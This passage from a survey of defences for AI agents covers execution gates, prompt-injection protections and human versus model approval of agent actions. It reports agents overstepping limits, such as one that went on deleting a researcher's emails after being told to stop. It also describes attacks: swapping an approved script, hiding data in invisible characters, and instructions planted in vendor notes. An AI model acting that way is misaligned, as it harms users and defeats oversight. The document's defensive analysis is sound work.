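*SecPO* (2026) takes the opposite approach. It trains a model to resist injected instructions and lets it read everything. In one test, the user asked the agent to check the rating of some newly bought shoes and order a different pair if it was below 4.0. The agent found a rating of 3.2, searched for alternatives and bought a better pair within the budget. Overall, the model completed 43 of 60 tasks on AgentDyn, a benchmark built around this kind of replanning, both with and without the training.

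Training therefore avoids the loss of tasks, at least on that benchmark, but its protection depends on how the model responds to attacks nobody has tried before. An organisation can use both approaches. Xiang and colleagues point out that training a model to resist attacks is much easier if the surrounding system lets it see only short, structured inputs instead of any possible text.

Neither approach can fully secure a request such as "do what Jane's email says". The user has asked the agent to follow instructions from the email, so an attacker's instruction looks like any other. On the three ReplanInject tasks of this type, between 14% and 28% of attacks on Trident succeeded when the user approved everything. The user can address this by saying more about what they want or by reviewing each action.

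### What a protected plan leaves exposed

These designs address prompt injection, only one of the four causes of a dangerous action. They assume the planner will write a reasonable plan if no attacker can influence it. If an overeager planner writes a program that deletes old rows to speed up a table, tracking the origin of values won't flag the deletion, because it was in the program from the start. Someone can at least read the complete program before it runs, which isn't possible when an agent chooses each step as it goes.

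An attacker can also do harm through the content of a permitted message. In the dual-model pattern, a quarantined model that drafts a reply may have access to private emails. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that an attacker could get the model to hide the emails' contents in the reply in invisible characters, which even a careful user might miss. None of the systems prevents a misleading summary either.

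Using several agents creates another gap. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes how an instruction planted in a database can pass from one agent to another. CaMeL's privileged model is safe because it reads only a trusted request. If that request comes from another agent that has read the database, it can no longer be trusted.

### Tokens, policies and lost tasks

On AgentDojo with GPT-4.1, CaMeL cost nearly three times as much per run as the undefended agent, and Trident cost about ten times as much, or 12 cents. That matters little for paying an invoice but could add up for an agent that handles thousands of emails a day. Trident also averaged 34 seconds per ReplanInject task with GPT-4.1 and 96 seconds with Sonnet 4.5. ACE's cost depends on the number of installed apps, because it compares each invented tool with each plausible app. With GPT-4.1, a request cost about 1 cent with one app installed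 and 27 cents with 26.

Users also have to specify and maintain CaMeL's policies, as its developers acknowledge. Willison is nervous about any design that requires ordinary users to think about policies. He has worked on application security for two decades and says he still hasn't fully worked out the permission system of Amazon's cloud service. An earlier version of *ACE* (2025) similarly notes that users have to label every source of information, and that the system won't detect a leak from a source they forgot to label.

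A policy can also be too strict and too lenient at once. In an example from Xiang and colleagues, CaMeL's payment rule for AgentDojo requires the recipient to come directly from the user. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill that arrived by email, the rule blocks the payment because the account number comes from the bill. But if the user asks the agent to pay Joe back for some flowers, and the agent looks up the price online, the rule allows the payment even if a malicious web page has inflated the price, because it restricts the recipient but not the amount.

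Detailed policies may matter less when the rest of the design is strong. Trident was also tested on ReplanInject with generic rules, which allowed all reading and required either the task's own policy or the user to permit each change. It completed 52.5% of tasks under attack, compared with 54.2% with the handwritten rules. The generic rules saved the administrator most of the writing, but users faced 1.07 approval requests per run instead of 0.91. If users approved everything, the share of successful attacks rose from 4.1% to 5.8%.

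## Checks between a proposed action and its execution

CaMeL and Trident both check an action against a policy just before it runs. Engineers can add the same kind of check, called an execution gate, to an ordinary agent that decides each step as it goes. *ConfGuard* (2026), a paper on agents that help maintain industrial machinery, describes a fixed policy outside the model as the dominant defence pattern for agents.

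### Three requirements from 1972

The idea comes from a study for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer even though any of them might write a malicious program. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, recommended building such systems around a reference monitor. The monitor compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what that program's user may do. It has to meet three requirements:

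1. The system must always invoke it. If some programs can skip the check, they become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the other two requirements themselves.
2. Nobody can tamper with it, since an altered monitor guarantees nothing.
3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it decides correctly in every case. Anderson writes in the study's second volume that this amounts to being able to prove it correct.

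Anderson rejected one commercial operating system partly because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to verify. He also warned that hiring experts to attack a system can reveal flaws but can't show that there are none.

A gate for an agent can meet these requirements fairly directly. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes one called ARM, which acts as a proxy for every call between the model and its tool server. ARM runs in a separate process that the agent can't modify, and it applies four layers of fixed rules that engineers can test one at a time.

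Whether the system always invokes such a gate depends on how a company installs it. *Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) notes that a gate on tool calls covers only the actions an agent declares, not what its scripts do once they run. The paper's own gate, also called KAIROS, is at the edge of a virtual machine, where tool calls and scripts produce the same kinds of file and network operations and the gate can check them all.

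Modern gates can also be small. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, describes one with 1,635 lines of Python and 17 rules. The core of *Agenra* (2026), another gate for tool calls, has proofs written for the proof checker Lean. But a gate depends on the software beneath it. Jing's gate relies on a Windows sandbox to keep the agent away from the gate's files, and Windows is far larger than the operating system Anderson rejected.

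### Input filters and instructions

An input filter checks text for hidden instructions before the model reads it, whereas a gate checks the action the model then proposes. Jing argues that filters aren't enough because an action can be dangerous even when every input was trustworthy, as when an overeager agent deletes old records. A filter can still help where a gate can't, for example by removing an instruction that would distort the agent's written answer without causing a tool call.

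An instruction such as "ask before deleting anything" leaves the decision to the model that proposes the deletion. A gate with fixed rules allows or blocks an action by the same criteria, whichever model proposes it.

### The parts of a gate

Suppose the agent has found the missing index and proposes adding it to the live database. It first submits the action as a typed record, with a separate field for each fact the gate needs, such as the operation, the database, the table and the columns. A rule can then check the table's name against a list. If the agent submitted a shell command instead, the gate would have to determine what the command does, and the same action can be written as many different commands.

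The gate then returns "allow", "ask" or "deny". The company might allow the agent to read performance statistics, make it ask before adding an index to a live table, and deny any request to delete a table. In Jing's system, "ask" means that a person has to approve the action within a fixed time, or the gate denies it.

An approval should cover only the exact content that will run. Gates usually ensure this with a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the content. Changing even one character changes the digest, so the gate can store the digest with the approval and later compare it with the digest of the content about to run.

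Each approval should also work only once, or an agent with permission to pay an invoice could pay it again next week. An earlier version of Jing's system allowed such reuse and blocked 77.8% of the relevant attacks, which rose to 100% once approvals became single-use. A double payment is still possible if the bank's confirmation gets lost, because the agent may ask again and receive a new approval for the same payment. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) therefore proposes tracking the action itself, regardless of which approval the agent presents. But software on the agent's side can't by itself guarantee that a payment happens exactly once when a failure leaves it unclear whether the first attempt went through.

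Just before the action runs, the executor (the component that can carry it out) checks the approval again because the content may have changed since the gate's decision, especially if a person took an hour to answer.

A gate should also fail closed, for instance by refusing actions when its policy file is missing. Microsoft accepted an "action-bound, fail-closed approval protocol" for its agent governance toolkit in September 2026, according to a citation in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026). Jing's system failed closed in 87.5% of tests with 32 deliberate faults, such as corrupted policies and missing files. But failing closed can hide bugs. A programming error made Jing's gate refuse every typed request of two kinds, and the overall figures didn't reveal it because the system only looked stricter.

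Finally, the gate logs each request, verdict and result where the agent can't change them. The log also has to be complete. When eight processes wrote to Jing's log at once, about 31% of the records were lost. A lock that made the processes take turns fixed this, but each entry took about 4.5 times as long to write.

### Approve, swap, execute

In the first version of Jing's system, the digest covered the typed record but not the file it referred to. Suppose the agent writes a script that adds the index, then submits a record to request permission to run the script on the live database. A reviewer reads the script and approves the request. The agent, perhaps following an attacker's instructions, then replaces the script's contents with a command that deletes the customer table. The record still names the same script and database, so its digest still matches, and the executor runs the new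 contents with a valid approval.

Jing tested seven versions of this attack on the real system, using a decoy file as the target. Two deleted the decoy. Jing then made the approval cover the exact bytes of the script and had the executor check them again before running it. None of the seven attacks ran after that. In the wider benchmark, adding the executor's check raised the number of blocked attacks of this general kind from 19 to 28 out of 31.

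A description can also be false from the start. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tests cases in which the agent's explanation names the payee the user asked for, but the payment goes to somebody else. A digest of the payment doesn't help if the reviewer reads only the explanation. Software outside the agent has to generate the description the reviewer reads, using the request that will run.

### KAIJU's rule

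Guerin and Guerin (2026), in *KAIJU*, reduce the gate's decision to three conditions, all of which must hold:

tool ∈ scope

impact(tool, arguments) ≤ min(intent, cap)

clearance(tool, arguments, user) = allow

Scope, impact, intent and clearance are all set outside the model. Scope is the list of tools that the company's policy permits. Impact measures how much a call can change, and the tool's author sets it at 0 for reading, 1 for writing and 2 for deleting. Intent is the highest impact allowed for the current task. A routine scheduled job gets 0, a person's request gets 1, and an explicit override gets 2. The company can also set a lower cap for a particular tool. Clearance comes from an outside service that holds the rules for each resource, such as which databases a given user may change.

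Guerin and Guerin give the example of a user who asks the agent to delete a temporary file at intent 1. Since the deletion has an impact of 2, the gate blocks it. The table adds three other cases, all with tools that are in scope:

| Proposed action | Impact | Intent | Cap on the tool | Clearance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the log of slow queries | 0 | 0 | None | Allow | Runs |
| Add an index to the live database | 1 | 1 | None | Service doesn't answer | Denied |
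| Delete a temporary file | 2 | 1 | None | Not needed | Denied |
| Delete a file with the shell tool | 2 | 2 | 1 | Not needed | Denied |

The gate evaluates the conditions that take the least work first, so it contacts the clearance service only if the other two hold. It also fails closed when that service is down, so an outage stops all the agent's work that needs clearance.

Guerin and Guerin argue that compromising one of the values does not compromise the whole gate, because different people control them. That is true when another condition would still block the action. But suppose a tool's author mistakenly labels a deletion as impact 0. If the tool is in scope and the user has clearance for the file, the deletion goes ahead even in a read-only task. The rule also treats all deletions alike, whether of a temporary file or the customer table, unless the clearance service distinguishes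 between them.

When an action fails, KAIJU reports the failure to the model but not the reason, which makes it harder for a manipulated model to test where the limits are. Guerin and Guerin compared speed and completion on 40 queries but didn't measure how well any of this stops attacks. KAIJU's fastest mode took 25 seconds on the hardest queries, compared with 44 for a conventional agent.

### SecureClaw's preview and commit

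Ma and Schmid (2026), in *SecureClaw*, combine a gate with limits on what the agent can read. They give the example of an agent that has to send an invoice to the person who approves payments:

1. The agent asks for the invoice. A gateway outside the agent stores the document and returns a reference number and a short summary with the vendor, the amount and the due date.
2. The agent plans its next step from the summary. It can pass the reference number along but can't use it to open the invoice.
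3. In the preview step, the agent proposes sending the invoice to the approver. The gateway adds the user, the session and the version of the invoice. A policy engine then checks the complete request and ties its approval to a digest that only trusted components can compute, because it depends on a secret key.
4. In the commit step, the executor recomputes the digest and checks that the approval is recent and unused. It then retrieves the invoice and sends it.

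Only the executor can use the email service. If the agent changes the recipient after the preview, the digest no longer matches and the executor sends nothing.

Ma and Schmid tested SecureClaw on three benchmarks. AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench (ASB) test whether agents can be made to take harmful actions, while AgentLeak tests for private data in an agent's answers, its messages to other agents and their shared memory. Faramesh also checks actions before they run, but it lets the agent read the data directly.

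| System | AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | ASB attacks that succeeded | AgentLeak attacks that leaked data | Harmless AgentDojo tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 31.5% | 91.7% | 94.0% | 70.1% |
| Faramesh | 22.9% | 0% | 94.0% | 60.8% |
| SecureClaw | 0.6% | 0% | 3.2% | 60.8% |

In Faramesh's results, a gate on actions stopped every attack on one benchmark but did not reduce leaks on another. An agent that has read a secret can repeat it to other agents or in its answer without taking any action that the gate covers. In a smaller test with 24 attacks, SecureClaw leaked data between agents in five cases without its reference numbers, and in none with the reference numbers but without its gate.

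The main tests used GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model that attackers can mislead easily, so the high rates without a defence are weak evidence about current models. In another test, which doesn't depend on the model, Ma and Schmid sent the executor 25 forged, altered or reused requests and four legitimate ones. It refused all 25 and accepted all four. This is good evidence that the commit step works as designed, although 25 cases can't cover every possible attack. The design also assumes that there is no other route to the email service.

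With SecureClaw, the share of harmless AgentDojo tasks completed fell by about nine percentage points. A policy check takes about 15 milliseconds, or 149 if the company splits the policy engine between two servers for privacy, which is a small delay compared with the 500 to 2,000 milliseconds a model typically needs to respond.

Unlike KAIJU, SecureClaw gives the agent a hint after a refusal, such as saving a draft and asking the user to confirm. On a sample of 50 ASB tasks, these hints raised completion from 70% to 86%, and no attack succeeded. The hints come from fixed templates and give only a general reason, which limits what an attacker can learn. For most office work, this seems a better compromise than giving no reason, as KAIJU does, because an agent that doesn't know why a step failed may waste time on alternatives that the gate will also block.

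### Jing's experiment

Jing, an independent researcher, measured how much each part of a gate contributes. The system has a planner that drafts actions, a gate that checks them, an executor that runs them and an auditor that reviews the log. Jing wrote 313 test cases: 54 normal tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 attempts to disguise a forbidden action, 31 attacks on the approval process and 32 deliberate faults.

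Jing ran the cases on eight variants of the system, most of which add protections to the previous one. The main results cover six variants. The attack figures cover 117 of the 122 disguised attacks, because the other five could not have run on any system.

| Variant | Disguised attacks permitted | Harmless tasks denied |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 98.3% | 0% |
| Rules applied to the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
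| Typed records only | 22.2% (of 18 attacks) | 0% |
| Full gate, accepting commands and typed records | 30.8% | 0% |
| Full gate with a file check at execution | 30.8% | 0% |
| Full gate with the file check and a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The full gate reduced the number of permitted attacks from 115 to 36, and the sandbox stopped 27 of those 36. The variants with and without the sandbox are otherwise identical, so the sandbox accounts for the entire fall from 30.8% to 7.7%. A company that installed the gate without a sandbox would still be exposed to nearly a third of these attacks. The file check made no difference here because it protects against a different kind of attack, in which changes are made after approval.

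All these figures count an "ask" verdict as permission, on the pessimistic assumption that an unsupervised agent would approve its own request. The figures would be lower if a person reviewed the requests and refused the dangerous ones. However, the 7.7% covers only disguised attacks. Jing also reports a "false allow" rate, apparently for the 74 openly dangerous operations, which was still 23.0% with the sandbox.

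#### Modelled and real results

The 7.7% and 11.1% figures come from a behavioural model, a program that predicts what the sandbox would block. Jing also ran 94 of the disguised attacks against the real sandbox. In 28 cases the run couldn't test the sandbox, for example because the command had no effect or the agent refused. Of the other 66 attacks, five (7.6%) had a real effect.

The close match with 7.7% is largely a coincidence. The behavioural model predicted that five of the 94 attacks would take effect, and five did, but none were the same. The count also makes the real failures look more serious than they were. Three deleted files inside the agent's workspace, and another was hard to interpret because the agent had created scratch files. Only one deleted a decoy outside the workspace, which the sandbox should have prevented.

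Jing then ran the same attacks with the real sandbox switched on and off. In 88 valid comparisons, the sandbox stopped 45 attacks that ran without it, and no attack ran only with the sandbox on. This test is the paper's best evidence for the sandbox's value because it uses the same attacks in both conditions and doesn't rely on predictions.

The experiment has other limits. Jing ran everything on one Windows computer and designed both the system and the test cases. The cases stayed fixed, but Jing used them to find and repair four faults in the system that a design review had missed. New attacks might therefore succeed more often than those tested.

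#### Instructions without a gate

To test whether an instruction could replace the gate, Jing gave 150 of the cases to Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra. The prompt told each model to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, and each model judged every case five times. Together they permitted 78.1% of the openly dangerous operations (349 of 447 usable answers) and 94.7% of the disguised attacks. A model's five answers all agreed in only 49% to 71% of cases, depending on the model, even at the setting that minimises randomness.

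The 78.1% figure also counts a request for approval as permission, even though a model that asks before a dangerous action has followed the instruction. The figure therefore describes what would happen if nobody were there to refuse, and overstates how often the models ignored the instruction. By this measure, GPT-6 Astra permitted 100% of dangerous operations, but it asked for approval in 32.7% of all its answers, including those on harmless tasks.

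Jing counted the gate's verdicts in the same way, so comparing the gate with the models is still informative. Based on the majority of the five answers, Claude Opus 5 permitted 89.8% of the disguised attacks, and the other two models permitted more. The gate with the sandbox permitted 7.7%, but it also denied 11.1% of harmless tasks, while Claude Opus 5 denied 3.3% and the other two models denied none. The models judged a smaller sample than the gate, so the exact differences are uncertain, but the gap in permitted attacks is too large to be explained by sample size.

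### What fixed rules miss

A gate can enforce its rules correctly and still permit a harmful action. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, tested a gate that checks whether stored instructions are genuine and which files a permission covers. It rejected all 750 forged, altered, reused or unsigned instructions, and across 1,350 trials the agent never removed a file outside its permission. But in 31 of 42 trials where an intermediary with a valid permission requested deletions, the agent deleted files that the permission covered. The gate allowed these deletions because its rules specified who had permission and for which files, but not whether a deletion had to make sense.

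The four AgentDojo attacks that succeeded against SecureClaw all used types of action that its policy allowed. In three, the attacker had chosen the action's target, and in the fourth, the agent changed the wrong object. More detailed rules could have caught these attacks, but someone would have had to write them. Agenra's proofs don't help with this, because a proven gate still can't enforce a rule missing from its policy.

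Some harmful results also build up over several steps. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. A note from a vendor contains hidden instructions. Later the agent asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The request looks fine on its own, because the user wanted the auditor to get a report. But if the hidden instructions led the agent to include individual invoices in the file, sending it breaks the user's condition. A digest guarantees that the auditor receives the approved file, but not that the file contains only totals. The paper proposes that the gate work out the combined effect of the earlier steps and compare it with the user's original limits.

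In a narrow field, fixed rules can sometimes test the meaning of a proposed action. *ConfGuard* checks whether the values in a maintenance agent's tool call are physically consistent with a calibrated model of the machine. It can reject an impossible value even from a trusted source. Few office tasks have an equivalent of physical laws to check against. For example, no formula can establish whether a customer meant to cancel an order.

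### Typed actions and mismatched limits

Typed records make rules more reliable, but the agent can request only what the vocabulary includes. An engineer diagnosing a slow database might combine several shell commands in a way nobody foresaw, and a gate that accepted only typed records would have no field for that combination. This limit also makes Jing's 22.2% for typed records hard to compare with the other results, because only 18 of the 117 attacks could go through that channel. With so few attacks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 45%. The later variants also accept shell commands, which lets the agent do more work but brings back the problem of interpreting them.

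A company can use both channels. Typed records suit a small number of actions with serious effects, such as payments and changes to live databases. Shell commands can stay inside a sandbox, where the gate doesn't have to interpret every one.

Jing's system denied 11.1% of harmless tasks because its gate and sandbox had different rules about where the agent could write. The gate allowed writing to the agent's workspace and a temporary folder, but the sandbox allowed it only in the folder where the session had started. The gate itself denied no harmless tasks, but the sandbox refused some that the gate had approved.

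The behavioural model's original figure was 20.4%, or 11 of 54 tasks. Jing reviewed them and found that the model had misclassified reading as writing in five cases, which left six. With so few tasks, the true rate could plausibly be between about 5% and 22%. A company can avoid much of this problem by generating the gate's list of writable folders and the sandbox's settings from the same file. Widening the sandbox until the refusals stop would expose some locations that the agent has no reason to change.

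### Holding an action before deciding

Many actions look the same at first whether they are harmless or part of an attack. A gate that has to allow or refuse them at once will either block useful work or let some attacks through. Hempel and colleagues designed KAIROS to postpone the decision. KAIROS holds a doubtful action while the agent carries on as if the action had succeeded, and decides only when it can no longer wait.

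In one example, an agent follows an online guide to set up a software project. One step is to install a small script that runs whenever the agent saves a version of its code. Many legitimate projects use such scripts, so KAIROS puts the new file in a temporary layer that only the agent can read. When the agent later saves its work, the script runs and tries to send the user's private key to an outside address. KAIROS blocks the transfer under its fixed policy and then discards the script because its purpose is now clear.

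On AgentDojo, a strict version of KAIROS that refused everything its policy couldn't approve completed 42.7% of harmless tasks. The version that postponed decisions completed 85.1%, about the same as an agent with no defence. It also cut attack success from 47.0% without a defence to 2.7%, and the strict version did no better. KAIROS added only about two milliseconds to each file operation and slightly less to each network request.

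Postponing works only for actions that can wait. KAIROS can hold a file change or an outgoing message, but if the agent needs a web page to continue, KAIROS has to allow or block the request immediately. Postponing therefore doesn't protect a customer's name in a search query. Tracing where data came from is also imperfect, and Hempel and colleagues assume that the agent doesn't deliberately disguise the source. By default, a language model decides on the actions that the policy leaves open, although a person can do this instead. The model reads some of the same untrusted text as the agent, so an attacker can try to manipulate it too, but it can't override the fixed policy.

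## Human approval and model approval compared

When an execution gate returns "ask", a reviewer decides whether the action runs. In coding agents, the reviewer was originally the user, who clicked to approve or deny each request. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both introduced a second model that can decide instead of the user. Anthropic made its version, auto mode, the default on several Claude Code plans in August. By November, it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

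### What human approval requires

Human approval prevents harm only if the person sees the action, understands what it would do, pays attention to it and can refuse it. Someone who meets these conditions is an excellent reviewer, because they know what they asked for and have to live with the result. In practice, each condition often fails.

A person can judge only what the harness displays. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the user had allowed every action in advance, so nobody reviewed the harmful one. In 31, the prompt displayed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows everything in the script.

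A reviewer can need information from elsewhere to understand an action. The report for the outside auditor, for example, looked harmless unless the reviewer knew how the agent had compiled it. People also overestimate how well they have checked an agent's work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes faulty in a way that no test revealed. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent faults and remained highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the fault but misread it. The study concerned finished code, but someone approving a command has a similar problem, because a dangerous command produces no error message until it runs.

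One remedy is to run the command provisionally. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tests approval in a harness that rolls back a command if the approver blocks it, so the decision can depend on what the command changed. This doesn't work for an email or a payment, which the harness can't undo.

A refusal also has to take effect. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and continued when she told it to stop. The approval requirement was only an instruction, and no gate enforced it. Even an enforced refusal may not prevent the action, because agents are built to look for another way after a denial, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, notes. The person may then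 have to recognise the same action in a different form.

### Approval fatigue

People tend to scrutinize requests for approval less as they receive more of them. This gradual decline is called approval fatigue, and researchers documented similar effects long before coding agents existed. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) told 102 people to reject any phone app that asked for certain permissions, such as deleting their photos, then had them install apps over three weeks. The share of risky apps they rejected fell from 87% to 64%. It ended at 76% among people whose warnings kept changing in appearance and 55% among those who always saw the same design. Evidence from medicine points to a somewhat different cause. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied 112 clinicians who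 typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year. Each additional reminder per patient visit was associated with a 30% drop in the likelihood of accepting one, but responses to newly introduced reminders didn't decline over time. If that finding carries over to agents, reducing the number of prompts would help more than redesigning them.

A gate can become less safe if it requires approval more often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion by modelling a reviewer who tires. The paper did not study real people, so its result shows that the effect is possible but not how many approval requests are too many.

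### Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers

In August 2026 Anthropic published a direct comparison of human and model approval. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it, though nothing dangerous ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring.

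Testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers refused six that auto mode allowed. Both missed 110. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

The gap is too large to be explained by sampling error, but the study's design limits what it can establish. The testers were working on somebody else's project and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed it. Each saw one blatant command, so the results provide little evidence about subtler ones. The study also didn't measure how many harmless actions each reviewer would have blocked. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the timing of the command at random, so the decline over a session may partly reflect differences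 between the testers who saw it late and those who saw it early. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells the product that performed better.

People were much more careful in Yan's study, also from August 2026. Yan asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of these excessive actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones.

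These participants may have done so much better than Anthropic's testers because they read plain descriptions instead of commands, made only 18 decisions, and should have refused more than a third of the actions. The 13.6% figure therefore isn't a fixed limit on human ability. But even in these favourable conditions, people approved about 40% of the actions they should have questioned. Some of these actions were trivial, such as an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% approved.

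Showing Yan's participants fewer approval prompts didn't help them block excessive actions. In a second group, a model let eight necessary actions run and referred the other ten to the person, including all seven excessive ones. This group blocked 53.9% of the excessive actions. A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, and blocked only about 40%. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Yan recruited some of the third group later, without random assignment, so comparisons with that group are less reliable. All three groups reported a high degree of control.

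Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A model graded each session for serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, meaning harm at least as severe as deleting rows from a production database. It found such harm in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is useful because the users were doing their own work. However, they had chosen their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

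### Prompts, plans and explanations

Claude Code users reject 3% of individual permission prompts but 39% of Claude's plans. Anthropic takes this contrast as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex. That is plausible, but most prompts are for harmless commands, so a fully attentive user might reject even fewer than 3%. Users who reject a plan also often just want a different approach. The figures suggest that people read plans and form opinions about them, but not that they would notice a dangerous step.

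Repeated approval is also poor evidence of what users want. *Let the Agent Do It?* attributes repeated approval partly to habit, fatigue and pressure to deliver work, and warns toolmakers not to treat it as permission to automate the same decision.

Adding explanations to make prompts more like plans may not stop people from missing errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested displays of this kind in three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. People missed small but important errors when the display listed the agent's steps with summaries. A version that focused on the steps gave them useful context but could also give them a reason to rely on the agent too much. An explanation written by the agent can also be false, like the one that named the right payee for a payment to somebody else.

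### How auto mode decides

When Claude proposes an action in auto mode, Claude Code handles it as follows, according to Anthropic:

1. Fixed rules allow tools that can't change anything, such as file search. They also allow edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect and reverse through version control.
2. Most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools, go to a classifier. This is a separate model that reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls.
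3. The classifier first gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it doesn't object, the action runs.
4. If it objects, it receives the same material again with instructions to reason carefully. Its second verdict decides.
5. After a block, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach instead of a way around the block. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code turns to the user. If there is no user to ask, it ends the process.

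The classifier doesn't receive Claude's own messages, so Claude can't persuade it to make a bad decision. It doesn't receive the results of tool calls either, because an attacker's text usually arrives in them. A separate filter scans those results before Claude reads them and adds a warning if they seem to contain an attack. When Anthropic gave the classifier everything, it did worse on overeager actions. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

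Hiding the results from the classifier can remove evidence it needs to judge an action. If Claude asks to cancel job 123 and the user never mentioned that number, the classifier can't tell whether Claude found it in a list or made it up.

The 0.4% false block rate reported earlier comes from 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's employees, and the 17% miss rate from 52 overeager actions in real sessions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. For example, a user might ask Claude to clean up a proposed code change, and Claude might do so by overwriting the project's shared history, which the request didn't cover. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions to fix the problem but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

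### How Codex Auto-review decides

OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026. It reviews far fewer actions than auto mode's classifier, because Codex relies first on its sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, any command that can run inside the sandbox runs without review. The agent has to request approval to cross the sandbox boundary, for example to contact a website or edit a file elsewhere on the computer.

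Codex sends the request to a second Codex agent, whose only job is to decide whether the action should run. This reviewer reads the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, the relevant tool calls and results, and the exact action proposed. It doesn't see the agent's hidden reasoning. It can look up missing facts with read-only commands, but rarely does. It then approves or denies the request and gives a reason.

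After a denial, Codex tells the agent not to pursue the same outcome by an indirect route. The agent has to find a materially safer alternative or ask the user. Three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, end the agent's turn. The user can approve one retry of the exact action the reviewer denied, but the reviewer also checks the retry and can deny it again if the policy forbids it.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the automatic reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. After the denials, the agent continued in a safer way in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. With manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted somebody.

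The snapshot measures interruptions but not safety, since nobody reports how many of the 713 approved actions were dangerous. Trębacz and colleagues tested safety on artificial cases, and the reviewer denied 90.3% of the overeager actions and 99.3% of the prompt injections in three serious categories. When they included destructive deletions and data tampering, the rate for prompt injections fell to 90.2%, mostly because the reviewer rated the extra cases as too minor to block.

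They also found that the reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. This suggests a false block rate of about 0.9%, but only if the users were right. If some users approved requests without reading them, some of the reviewer's denials may have been correct.

### Tests by outside companies

Anthropic worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, on a two-week test in which Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the project it was protecting. Apollo then repeated the test, partly with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Auto mode also improved on the unseen attacks, catching about half of those it had previously missed and missing about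 2% of those it had previously caught.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare Claude Code with Codex. Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, using attacks designed to cause irreversible harm such as fraud or data theft:

| System | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Three Claude models in auto mode | 0% |
| The latest Claude models with approval checks off | 0.09% on average |
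| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with full access | 19.03% |

Even without auto mode, the Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks, so this test can't show how much auto mode adds. It is better evidence for Auto-review, which cut successful attacks by more than two thirds, although OpenAI released a new version shortly before Anthropic published the results. Trajectory Labs had refined the attacks against an older Claude model and didn't adapt them to the systems under test. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that a researcher who looked for weaknesses in auto mode later got past it in most of a handful of attempts. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection.

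### Limits the user never stated

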